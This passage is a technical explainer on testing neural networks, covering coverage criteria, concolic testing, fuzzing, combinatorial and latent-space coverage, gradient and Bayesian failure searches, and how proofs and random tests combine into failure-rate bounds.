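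The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect because the other neurons keep their states but not their values. In one of the study's examples, a neuron switches off between the two inputs, and the sum entering a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14. But another neuron in the first one's layer rises from 0 to 2 and, with a weight of −7, contributes the whole −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the sum would have been 0, which the study still counts as active.

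### Generating a test for each uncovered cell

Random inputs rarely meet such specific conditions, so Sun and colleagues use concolic testing, which alternates between running the network on concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, describe the general method. For ReLU networks, it works like this:

1. The program chooses an uncovered cell and an existing test that comes close to reaching it.
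2. It runs the network on that test and records which ReLUs are active. With these states fixed, the network is linear.
3. It changes the states that the cell requires, and a linear-programming solver looks for the nearest input that produces them.
4. It runs the network on the new input, records which cells the input covers, and continues with the next uncovered cell.

In the one-input example, a test at x = 0.4 leaves ReLU(x − 0.5) inactive. To activate it, the solver keeps ReLU(x) active, requires x − 0.5 to be at least 0, and returns x = 0.5.

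On ten small MNIST networks, this method reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two very similar images received different labels. The solver is too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so for those Sun and colleagues search for test pairs by following gradients, which may miss pairs that exist.

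Coverage-guided fuzzing needs neither a solver nor gradients. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted it from ordinary software to neural networks. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the changed input reaches new coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and may change it again later. The fuzzer reports any input that triggers an error the user has described.

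TensorFuzz counts an input as new coverage when its neuron values are farther than a chosen distance from those of every earlier input. This works for almost any kind of network, but it does not give a percentage covered because there is no fixed list of cells. Odena and Goodfellow tried it on a digit classifier with 98% accuracy and deliberately careless numerical code. None of the MNIST images caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. Unlike a solver, a fuzzer cannot aim at a particular cell, and Marijan and Gotlieb point out that it may never reach a given test objective.

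### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage is often too easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images reach almost 100% coverage. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), testers can still find new failures after that point.

Finer criteria are harder to satisfy but not necessarily better at finding faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the cells that such criteria define, but few natural images. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage had contributed little.

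Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They attacked eight image and driving networks with two standard methods, adding a term that raises neuron coverage by spreading activity more evenly over each layer. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They then examined how coverage correlated with how often the attacks succeeded, how natural the images looked by two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the classes.

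| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that people have collected. An attack that must also activate new neurons has less freedom to fool the network, so its lower success rate is unsurprising. The study also counts only successful attacks as defects, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

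*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) also found coverage-guided generation less effective than gradient-based attacks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several criteria and concludes that many are not sensitive to how varied a test set is or how well it reveals defects.

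*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage, even under better criteria, may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set, because neurons respond to features the network learned in training. If neither set contains cyclists, the network may have no neurons for cyclists, and coverage can be high even though the test set omits them.

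### Layer-wise and distribution-aware criteria

Some researchers have responded with criteria that use more information about the network. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate how important the parts of each layer are and use these estimates to judge how varied a test set is. Surprise coverage measures how far a test's neuron values are from those of the training data, and divides the range of distances into cells.

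Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, uses covariances between neurons instead of cells and thresholds. For a layer with m neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's own variance, and divides the sum by m². The network's total is the sum over its layers. A high value is supposed to indicate a varied test set.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 for two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests for which it outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's designers had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if the small ones do.

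Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The lowest NLC value was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so NLC reflects little of what happens in the other layers. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

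Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the neurons vary together. However, the determinant is zero whenever even one neuron in the layer has the same output for every test. They acknowledge that using it would not solve the problems with order and stopping.

They think a better way to compare criteria is to insert faults into networks and see which test sets detect them. In a small trial with 101 faulty networks, the CIFAR-10 test images detected 44, and slightly perturbed images that had not changed the original network's predictions detected 46.

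Few studies have isolated the effect of coverage in this way. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found no agreement on how to evaluate coverage criteria. They list 36 studies that count the inputs or errors a generator produced, but only eight that examine whether the coverage guidance made a difference.

### Covering weather, time of day and road type

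Testers can find untested conditions, such as fog at night for a driving network, by dividing the input space into cells. Coverage figures based on neurons do not reveal these gaps. To define the cells, testers list the factors that matter in the system's operational design domain, such as weather, time of day and road type, and give each factor a few possible values. Each combination of values is a cell, and every recorded or simulated scene belongs to one.

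These cells do not depend on the network, so the figure remains valid after retraining. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when it combines such independent measures with structural ones.

However, the number of cells grows quickly, and ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations. Testers can keep the number manageable with t-way combinatorial coverage, also called projection coverage, which considers only t factors at a time. For every choice of t factors, it counts all possible combinations of their values and measures the share that appears in at least one test. A weighted version requires important combinations to appear several times.

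With t = 2, ten yes/no factors form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 cells. Six tests can cover all of them.

| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Night | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Motorway | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Roadworks | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bend | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
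| Slope | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Heavy traffic | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dirty lens | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Faded markings | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Truck ahead | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every factor is "no" in test 1, which covers "no" and "no" for every pair. In the other five tests, each factor is "yes" in a different set of three. Any two sets of three out of five share at least one test, which gives "yes" and "yes". Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations. Five tests would not be enough for ten factors, but seven can cover all pairs of 15 factors, which have 32,768 combinations.

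The six tests cover 660 of the 960 three-factor combinations, or 69%, and miss any failure that needs one of the others. For example, a network that fails only when there is a truck ahead in the rain at night would pass all six, because no test combines those three conditions. Twelve well-chosen tests can cover every three-factor combination, but may still miss failures that need four factors.

Full pairwise coverage can also miss failures that involve only one or two factors. "Rain" may mean drizzle or a downpour, and the tests contain only a few of the many possible scenes for each pair. The list of factors may also leave out something important, such as low sun. If testers add low sun, they have to remove its pairing with night from the total number of pairs to cover, because the two cannot occur together.

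Researchers have applied the same idea to combinations of neuron states. Marijan and Gotlieb report that this work covers only pairs of states and scales poorly to large networks.

### Coverage of a latent space

People may be unable to list every way in which images differ, but a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder (VAE), can learn a substitute for the list. A VAE's encoder maps an image to a few latent variables, and its decoder turns these back into an image. Testers can divide the range of each latent variable into slices and measure how many combinations of slices their test images reach. Eight variables with ten slices each have 100 million combinations, but only 2,800 pairs of slices from different variables.

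Kim and colleagues describe Input Distribution Coverage, a 2023 method that applies combinatorial testing to a VAE's latent space and does not use the tested network's states. They report that its results correlate strongly with fault detection.

Latent variables have no names, so an empty cell is harder to interpret than one labelled "fog at night", although a tester can decode a point from it and look at the image. If none of the images used to train the VAE shows snow, the latent space may have no cells for snow, and a test set without snow can still reach 100% coverage. Proofs through a generator have the same limitation.

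### Invalid tests can raise coverage

Programs that generate tests to increase coverage may produce images that the network would never receive in use. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked the output of DeepXplore and two other tools, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight networks that classify digits. They used a variational autoencoder to estimate how well each test fitted the training data, and set a threshold that separated digits from unrelated images such as clothing. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid by this standard, including every test from DeepConcolic.

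Invalid tests still activate neurons. For one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the number to 42. A tester who looked only at the coverage figure would think the test set had improved.

Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests under four criteria. The invalid tests covered at least as much in 72% of the comparisons, but that share is inflated because one test generator, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 59%.

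Adding the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's search goal produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers from street photographs, with neuron coverage at least as high. All the tests from the new version counted as valid because it discarded any that the VAE rejected. These results don't show whether people would agree with the VAE.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people whether generated test images were valid. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images from five generators and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. The rate of invalid tests depends on the generator and on who or what judges the images.

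Even a valid image can cause a false alarm. Most generators give a changed image its original label, but Riccio and Tonella found that this label is sometimes wrong. If a generator turns a 3 into something that people read as an 8, a network that classifies it as an 8 is correct, but the test counts as a failure.

### Untested inputs in a covered cell

In the one-input example, tests at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 both pass, and together they reach both activation patterns possible for x above 0. Coverage is therefore 100% even under the strictest criterion in the first table, although the failing inputs are in the same cell as the test at 0.4.

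The zero-failure bound from the previous section shows how little one passing test establishes. If the tester picks one input at random from a cell and it passes, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence only that the property holds on at least 0.1% of the cell. If a program constructed the input to reach the cell, the tester cannot claim even this, because the input is not a random sample.

A coverage figure of 100% means that each cell on a stated list contains at least one test input. A claim about the other inputs in those cells requires either many random samples from each cell or a proof for the whole cell.

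## Directing tests at likely failures and unproved parts

A coverage target gives every unreached cell the same priority, so testers who have time for only some cells need a way to rank them. They may test a region early because the network will probably fail there, because inputs from it are common in use, or because no verifier has proved the property on it. These criteria often produce different rankings. For example, a driving network may be most likely to fail in fog at night, although little driving takes place in those conditions, and the regions a verifier leaves undecided may contain no failures.

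### Following the gradient inside a box

The standard search for a failure near a given input is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a box, access to the network's weights, and a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing. For classifiers, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, define this score as

J(x) = max over i ≠ y of (fᵢ(x) − f_y(x))

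where y is the correct label and fᵢ(x) is the probability the network gives to class i. The score is negative while the network is right and reaches zero when a wrong class draws level. The search works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the score, which shows for each input whether a small increase would raise or lower it.
3. Move every input by a fixed step in the direction that raises the score.
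4. If an input has left its permitted range, set it to the nearest limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from the second step until the score reaches zero or the search has used up its steps. In the second case, start again from another random point, until the budget runs out.

The one-input example from the section on splitting, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, shows why the restarts matter. Here x ranges from 0 to 1, the property is f(x) > 0.3, and the score is 0.3 − f(x). Starting from x = 0.4, the search reaches the failure at x = 0.2 in four steps of 0.05. Starting from x = 0.8, it never moves, because f is flat there and the gradient is zero. Half of all starting points are in this flat region, but the chance that ten random starts all land there is one in 1,024.

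Each step of a gradient-based search takes one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs the network has. A tester without access to the weights would have to estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes about 150,000 runs per step for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Searches that avoid gradients therefore usually vary only a few quantities or choose their tests at random.

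### Bayesian search on part of an image

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, combine the two approaches. Their tool, BayesWarp, uses gradients to decide which part of an image to change, but not to decide how to change it. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly:

1. BayesWarp computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences the classification. It keeps the top 10% of pixels, discards small fragments, and draws boxes around the rest. The boxes may cover up to 60% of the image.
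2. It lays a coarse grid over this area and assigns each cell one number, the amount to add to the pixels there. The grid has 16 cells for ImageNet photographs, four for CIFAR-10 and only one for MNIST.
3. It chooses a target, the wrong class with the highest probability.
4. It draws 32 candidate changes. A statistical model of the earlier results predicts a score for each candidate and the uncertainty of that prediction. BayesWarp tries the candidate for which the sum of the two is highest.
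5. It runs the network, saves the image if the class has changed, and updates the model. If the score has barely improved, it adds random noise.
6. Once it has spent the budget for one target class, it returns to the original image and tries the next. In the experiments, it stopped after 10,000 changed images per original.

The sum in the fourth step keeps the search from settling too early. A candidate with a predicted score of −0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.4 ranks above one with a predicted score of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.05.

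If t is the probability of the target class and o that of the original class, the score is λt − (1 − λ)o, with λ = t/(t + o). Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original class to strengthening the target. The weight has no such effect, because

λt − (1 − λ)o = (t² − o²)/(t + o) = t − o

The score is simply the difference between the two probabilities, which is the PGD score with a single wrong class.

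The researchers compared BayesWarp with three tools that use neuron activity to guide the search: ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest. Each tool started from the same 100 images per dataset, although only two of the three ran on each dataset. The table shows the number of failures found, rounded to the nearest ten, by the best of these tools and by the best overall version of BayesWarp. The last two columns show BayesWarp's results when it could change the whole image and when random choices replaced its statistical model.

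| Network | Best other tool | BayesWarp | Whole image | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 1,820 | 3,190 | 1,930 | 160 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 1,650 | 3,830 | 2,090 | 190 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 4,120 | 4,750 | 2,580 | 240 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 4,090 | 5,260 | 3,110 | 260 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 4,630 | 5,750 | 2,690 | 290 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 4,390 | 5,600 | 2,910 | 280 |

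BayesWarp and NSGen both found failures for all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. On MNIST, BayesWarp found failures for 47% to 49% of the images, compared with 21% to 24% for ADAPT. On LeNet-4, BayesWarp reached lower neuron coverage than ADAPT (59.8% against 74.6%) but found 75% more failures, which is further evidence against using coverage as a search goal.

The results in the last column need to be replicated. Before rounding, each of the six figures is exactly 5% of the full method's figure for the same network. Independent measurements on six networks would be very unlikely to give the same ratio every time, so the benefit of the statistical model remains uncertain.

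A "failure" here is any changed prediction, even if the new class is correct for the changed image. To check for such cases, Duan and colleagues used a separate image model to compare each failing image with its original. The model rated 71% of BayesWarp's failures as highly similar to their originals, compared with 58% for NSGen and 32% for ADAPT. BayesWarp also lets pixel values go up to 10% beyond the normal range, so some of its images could not occur as ordinary image files.

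Retraining on 1,000 of the failures raised three networks' accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Retraining on images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points.

### Many robustness regions at once

A search around one image says little about the rest of the network, and it may cross a boundary where the class ought to change. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, address both problems by testing balls around many images in the same run. Their tool, MuL2, needs only the network's outputs, a set of correctly classified images, a radius r and a time limit:

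1. MuL2 picks an image and a random direction, and moves to a point at distance r.
2. It sets any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.
3. It runs the network on the result. If the class is the same as the original image's, it moves on.
4. If the class has changed, MuL2 checks whether the new point also lies within r of an image with a different label. If it does, the correct class is uncertain and MuL2 discards the point. Otherwise it records a fault, along with the correct and the predicted class.
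5. It stops when time runs out, and reports the number of faults and the number of different confusions, such as "3 classified as 8".

Testing only the surface of the ball loses little, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 784 dimensions, 86% of the volume of a ball with radius 4 is more than 3.99 from the centre. Downing and Bultan compared the variants in two-hour runs with 1,000 images each.

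| Sampling | LeNet1 (MNIST) | LeNet5 (MNIST) | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball, discard points out of range | 4,477 | 122 | 1,188 |
| Surface, discard points out of range | 4,897 | 123 | 1,242 |
| Whole ball, adjust them | 10,665 | 534 | 1,561 |
| Surface, adjust them | 10,798 | 554 | 1,655 |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting out-of-range pixel values. On MNIST, the variants that instead discarded out-of-range points rejected more than 98% of their samples. Once the tool adjusted the values, sampling from the surface of the ball instead of the whole ball added at most 6%.

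The check for overlapping regions is a prominent part of the method, but it removed few reported faults. With larger radii, chosen to make more regions overlap, it rejected 279 of 15,573 reported faults for LeNet1, 342 of 12,098 for LeNet5 and 184 of 5,158 for ResNet20. It can detect an uncertain area only if the chosen set includes images from both sides of the boundary, so false alarms may remain.

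MuL2 also works on large networks. With 2,000 ImageNet photographs and two hours per network, it found 1,310 faults of 132 kinds in ResNet50 and 909 faults of 194 kinds in Inception-V3. On a network that identifies Chinese street signs with 98% accuracy, it found 390 altered images of an exclamation-mark sign that the network classified as a crosswalk sign.

Downing and Bultan report that MuL2 found more faults than three other tools, but the comparisons are uneven. DeepConcolic counts any two nearby inputs with different classes as a fault, which is a different kind of fault from those MuL2 counts. DeepHunter, a fuzzer that applies typical image changes, found many kinds of fault within five minutes and then levelled off. MuL2 overtook it in the number of kinds found at a radius of 9.5, but not at 9. DeepRover is an attack designed to find one failure per image with few runs, whereas MuL2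 can count thousands of similar failures around one weak image.

### Inputs that are common in use

A failure that users will never encounter may not deserve the first test. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the input distribution in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine such a profile with tests of small cells. If wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies, the failure rate in use is

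λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Their procedure needs some labelled data and a sample of inputs from use, which can be unlabelled:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that each should have only one correct label. The smallest distance between differently labelled data points indicates the right size.
2. Estimate each cell's weight wᵢ from the density of the sample around it.
3. If there are too many cells to test, rank them by weight and keep the highest until they account for, say, 99% of the profile.
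4. Run the network on random inputs from each of these cells to estimate λᵢ.
5. Add up the products. For the omitted cells, assume either that every input fails or that the average rate applies.

With the stricter assumption and a 99% cutoff, the omitted cells alone add one percentage point, so nobody could use this method to show a failure rate below 1%.

Zhao and colleagues first tried the procedure on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. Weighting the cells by data density raised the average failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the network failed most often near the class boundary, where the data were also densest. For MNIST, they divided the eight-dimensional latent space of a variational autoencoder and tested the 170,000 most common cells. Weighting lowered the estimated failure rate from 10.7% to 3.7%. At 0.43 seconds per cell, testing the cells one after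 another takes about 20 hours.

The results for the square are probably too optimistic. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, almost four times the estimated rate. One possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled data. The researchers treated the network's own majority answer as the correct label in these cells, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as having no failures.

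Their upper limit on the failure rate, 0.490% with 97.5% confidence, also looks too low. Their formula gives this limit only if the 0.000004 they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Huang and colleagues choose where to search by considering both which inputs are likely to occur in use and where the network is likely to fail. They prefer starting images that lie in dense parts of the data distribution and around which a separate indicator predicts low robustness. A genetic algorithm then searches near each image for natural-looking failures. It combines and changes candidate images over many rounds, with one goal favouring misclassification and the other image quality.

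### A case with two cells

Suppose a driving network has only two kinds of input, and a tester runs 1,000 random tests on each.

| | Clear day | Fog at night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 95% | 5% |
| Failures in 1,000 tests | 1 | 40 |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.1% | 4% |
| Share × rate | 0.095% | 0.2% |

The estimated failure rate in use is 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%. Fog at night is a small share of use but accounts for about two thirds of this rate, so the next batch of tests should go there. After each batch, the tester updates the estimates and again chooses the cell with the largest product. Testing can stop when the budget runs out or when every product is below a chosen tolerance.

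This rule can neglect a cell with no recorded failures. If all 1,000 clear-day tests had passed, the product would be zero and the cell would never get another test. But by the zero-failure bound, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.69% at 99.9% confidence, which would add up to 0.66 percentage points to the failure rate in use. Fog at night has a higher upper limit, about 6%, but would add at most 0.3 points. A cautious tester would therefore rank the cells by the most they could add and return to clear days first.

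The largest product shows where most failures in use come from. To estimate the overall failure rate precisely, statisticians instead divide the tests in proportion to wᵢ√(λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)). With the figures in the table, about three quarters of the tests would go to clear days.

### Passing unproved program paths to a tester

Directing tests at unproved parts began with ordinary software. A model checker tries to prove properties of a program by exploring its possible states, and traditionally reports nothing useful if it runs out of time. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) changed the checker's output to a condition under which the program is proved correct. Another tool can then work on the cases the condition leaves out.

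One of their examples is a program with two branches. In the first, a loop counts to a million and the program asserts that the counter is at least a million. In the second, the program multiplies two variables, 5 and 6, and asserts that the product is at least 5. An analysis based on linear arithmetic proves the first assertion but cannot handle the multiplication. Its condition therefore covers everything except the second assertion. A second analysis, which tracks exact values, checks that 30 is at least 5 and skips the loop, which would otherwise take it a million steps to follow.

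Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues (2018) developed this exchange between verifiers further in *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*. *Conditional Testing* (2019) applies a similar idea to test generators, in which the first generator passes on a list of the goals it has covered and the second works on the remaining goals.

Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim, in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, turn the condition into a smaller program, called the residual program, that any standard tester can run. They build it in two ways:

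- **Extraction** follows the program and the condition in parallel and cuts off every path at the point where the condition shows it to be safe. The residual program contains an error exactly when the original does.
- **Slicing** removes every statement that cannot affect an unproved assertion. If the slice is safe, so is the original.

Across seven small programs, the tester generated 131 tests for the complete programs, 93 after slicing and 179 after extraction. Extraction can increase the number because it copies parts of loops that the verifier had already followed for a few iterations. Fewer tests did not always save time. For one program, slicing reduced the number of tests from 16 to 6, but the total time rose from 4.7 to 5.1 seconds because building the slice took more time than the smaller number of tests saved. Testing the complete program was the fastest option for four of the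 seven.

Another problem is that the verifier assumed numbers never overflow, meaning they never exceed the largest value the computer can store. Some programs contained overflow errors, and the tester could find them only if the residual program still included the relevant code.

*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, describes a tool that tracks the assumptions made by a static analyser, which examines code without running it. In their example, a bank program adds a deposit to a balance and asserts that the balance has not fallen. The analyser proves this assuming that the addition does not overflow. The tool adds the assumption to the code as a condition, and the tester then abandons any test for which it holds, since the proof already covers that test. Only one test remains, and it produces the overflow. The tool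 can also put the tests that violate the most assumptions first.

On 101 methods (small units of code) written in C#, the combined technique generated 16% fewer tests than the same tester without this guidance, but 7% more tests that covered unproved cases. It found five more failing tests, though Christakis and colleagues note that a failing test of an isolated method is not necessarily a bug. On the 72 methods for which all the variants covered equally many unproved cases, testing time fell from 210 to 100 seconds. This excludes the static analysis, which averaged 1.9 seconds per method, or roughly 137 seconds for the 72 methods, so the technique saves time only if the developers would run the analysis anyway.

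### Undecided boxes as a test plan

When a network verifier splits the input region into boxes, its list of undecided boxes is similar to a condition, because it describes exactly what remains to be checked. The tester takes this list and a budget, ranks the boxes by volume or by how likely inputs are to fall in them during use, and runs PGD in each. If PGD finds no counterexample in a box, the box stays undecided and can go back to the verifier. The process ends when no boxes remain or the budget runs out.

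Some verifiers already search for counterexamples. Davis and colleagues describe VERAPAK, whose falsifier can use PGD or two other gradient attacks. When the verifier in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) cannot verify a set, it searches that set for a counterexample before splitting it, guided by the set of possible outputs it has just computed.

Testing only the undecided boxes saves more tests when the verifier has proved more of the region. If 98% of a region is verified, 49 out of 50 random tests on the whole region would repeat what is already proved. Running the same number of tests only in the undecided boxes gives those boxes 50 times as many. This would save practically nothing in the MNIST cube, where the verified balls fill almost no volume.

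Boxes also lack the program paths that make residual testing effective for software. Executions that follow the same path perform the same operations, so one solver query can produce a test for all of them. Slicing can also delete code that no unproved path needs. A network performs the same operations for every input, and the tester usually has to run all of it even if some ReLUs cannot change state within a box. The nearest equivalent of a path is an activation pattern, but a single undecided box may contain an enormous number of these patterns.

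An unproved assertion identifies a statement that might be wrong. An undecided box shows only that the verifier's bounds were too loose, which may be unrelated to any failure. After neuron splitting, a tester can't easily draw random inputs from the undecided part.

The static analyser's unproved assumptions, however, have a direct counterpart in network verification. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, much as the analyser assumes that numbers do not overflow. A tester could therefore add some verified boxes to the list, starting with those whose proofs have the smallest margin, and test inputs from them on the deployed hardware.

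### Why directed failures do not give a failure rate

All these methods find failures more often than random use would, so the share of their tests that fail overestimates the failure rate in use. In the two-cell case, 41 of 2,000 tests (2.05%) failed, which is seven times the estimated rate in use, because the tester ran half of the tests in conditions that make up only 5% of use.

If the tester knows the probability q(x) of choosing each input and the probability p(x) of that input in use, the bias is easy to correct. Each failure counts p(x)/q(x) times instead of once. A clear-day failure counts 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times and a fog failure 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times, so the corrected rate is

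(1 × 1.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 2,000 = 0.295%

Zhao and colleagues describe how other researchers used this kind of sampling to find many misclassifications and still get an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable if the tester runs too few tests on a common kind of input. Suppose clear days make up 95% of use and have a true failure rate of 0.1%, but only 10 of 1,000 tests take place on them. About 99% of the time, all ten will pass and the overall estimate will be near 0.2%. About 1% of the time, one will fail, and because that failure has a weight of 95, the estimate will rise to almost 10%. The estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to it.

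The same correction applies to undecided boxes. In the one-input example from the section on measuring the verified share, the property was violated throughout 12.5% of the region and left undecided in another 12.5%, from x = 0.125 to 0.25. The property fails up to x = 0.2, so about 60% of random tests in the undecided part would fail. The violation rate of the whole region is 0.125 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 20%.

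No such correction is available for PGD, BayesWarp or MuL2. PGD moves towards failures from wherever it starts, and BayesWarp chooses each test based on earlier results, so neither has a known probability of reaching a given input. MuL2's adjustments move many different points onto the same pixel limits. It also never tests the area close to the original image, and weighting cannot make up for inputs that a search could not have chosen. Testers can repair the failures these tools find, but they need a separate random sample to estimate how often the network fails.

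## Combining proofs, tests and run-time safeguards

Verifiers usually leave part of a region undecided, and random tests can only put an upper bound on how often the network fails there. Users can combine the two results into a single bound on the failure rate for the whole region. A system can also use the verifier's results at run time by relying on the network only where the proof succeeded.

### A limit from proofs and tests together

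Let V be the probability that an input in use falls in the verified region. The network cannot violate the property there, so every failure comes from the remaining share, 1 − V. If the failure rate among the remaining inputs is at most u with confidence a, then with the same confidence

overall failure rate ≤ V × 0 + (1 − V) × u = (1 − V)u

Suppose V is 0.95 and the network passes 3,000 random tests on the remaining inputs. The zero-failure bound gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001, at 95% confidence. The limit on the overall failure rate is then about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 inputs. Without any proofs, a tester would need about 60,000 passing tests to establish the same limit. On average, 57,000 of those would fall in the verified region, where the proof already rules out failures.

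Partial verification saves the work of running and judging tests on verified inputs. A tester who cannot generate inputs directly from the unverified part has to draw about 60,000 from the whole distribution and discard the verified ones. This is still worthwhile if each test needs a long simulation or a person to judge the output.

If an input falls in a verified region with probability V, proofs reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of 1/(1 − V). This halves the number when V = 0.5 and divides it by 100 when V = 0.99. A high V is realistic for networks with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but not for image classifiers, whose verified balls rarely contain new images.

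### When an assumption fails

The limit of 0.00005 is only as reliable as its assumptions. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the others stay fixed.

| What goes wrong | Actual limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% is a share of volume, and only 80% of real inputs fall in the verified region | 0.0002 | 4 times |
| The tester draws the 3,000 inputs from the whole distribution, so only about 150 are unverified | 0.001 | 20 times |
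| The tests are frames from 30 recordings, and all frames of a recording pass or fail together | 0.0048 | 95 times |
| The test oracle misses half of the failures | 0.0001 | 2 times |
| The property fails on 0.1% of the "verified" inputs because of rounding or a faulty verifier | 0.001 | 20 times |
| After deployment, 30% of inputs fall outside the verified region | 0.0003 | 6 times |

The third row shows a mistake that is easy to make with driving data. If neighbouring frames are almost identical, 3,000 of them may contain no more information than 30 independent tests. The fourth row assumes that the oracle misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests place no limit on that kind. The only certain limit is then 0.05, the whole unverified share.

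V is often an estimate too. If 950 of 1,000 recorded inputs fall in the verified region, V is at least 0.937 with 95% confidence. Using 0.937 for V raises the overall limit to 0.000063, and the confidence that both estimates are correct may be as low as 90%.

One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.00008. If the developers then retrain the network, they have to repeat the proofs and tests, because both apply only to the old weights.

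### Distribution shift

A proof covers every input in its region, however often that input occurs, so it remains valid when conditions change, but V and u do not. Suppose a collision-avoidance system moves to busier airspace and the share of unverified inputs rises from 5% to 30%. If the unverified inputs are of the same kinds as before, in the same proportions, the limit rises to 0.0003, as in the last row of the table. If they are of new kinds, the old tests provide no limit for them, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.3.

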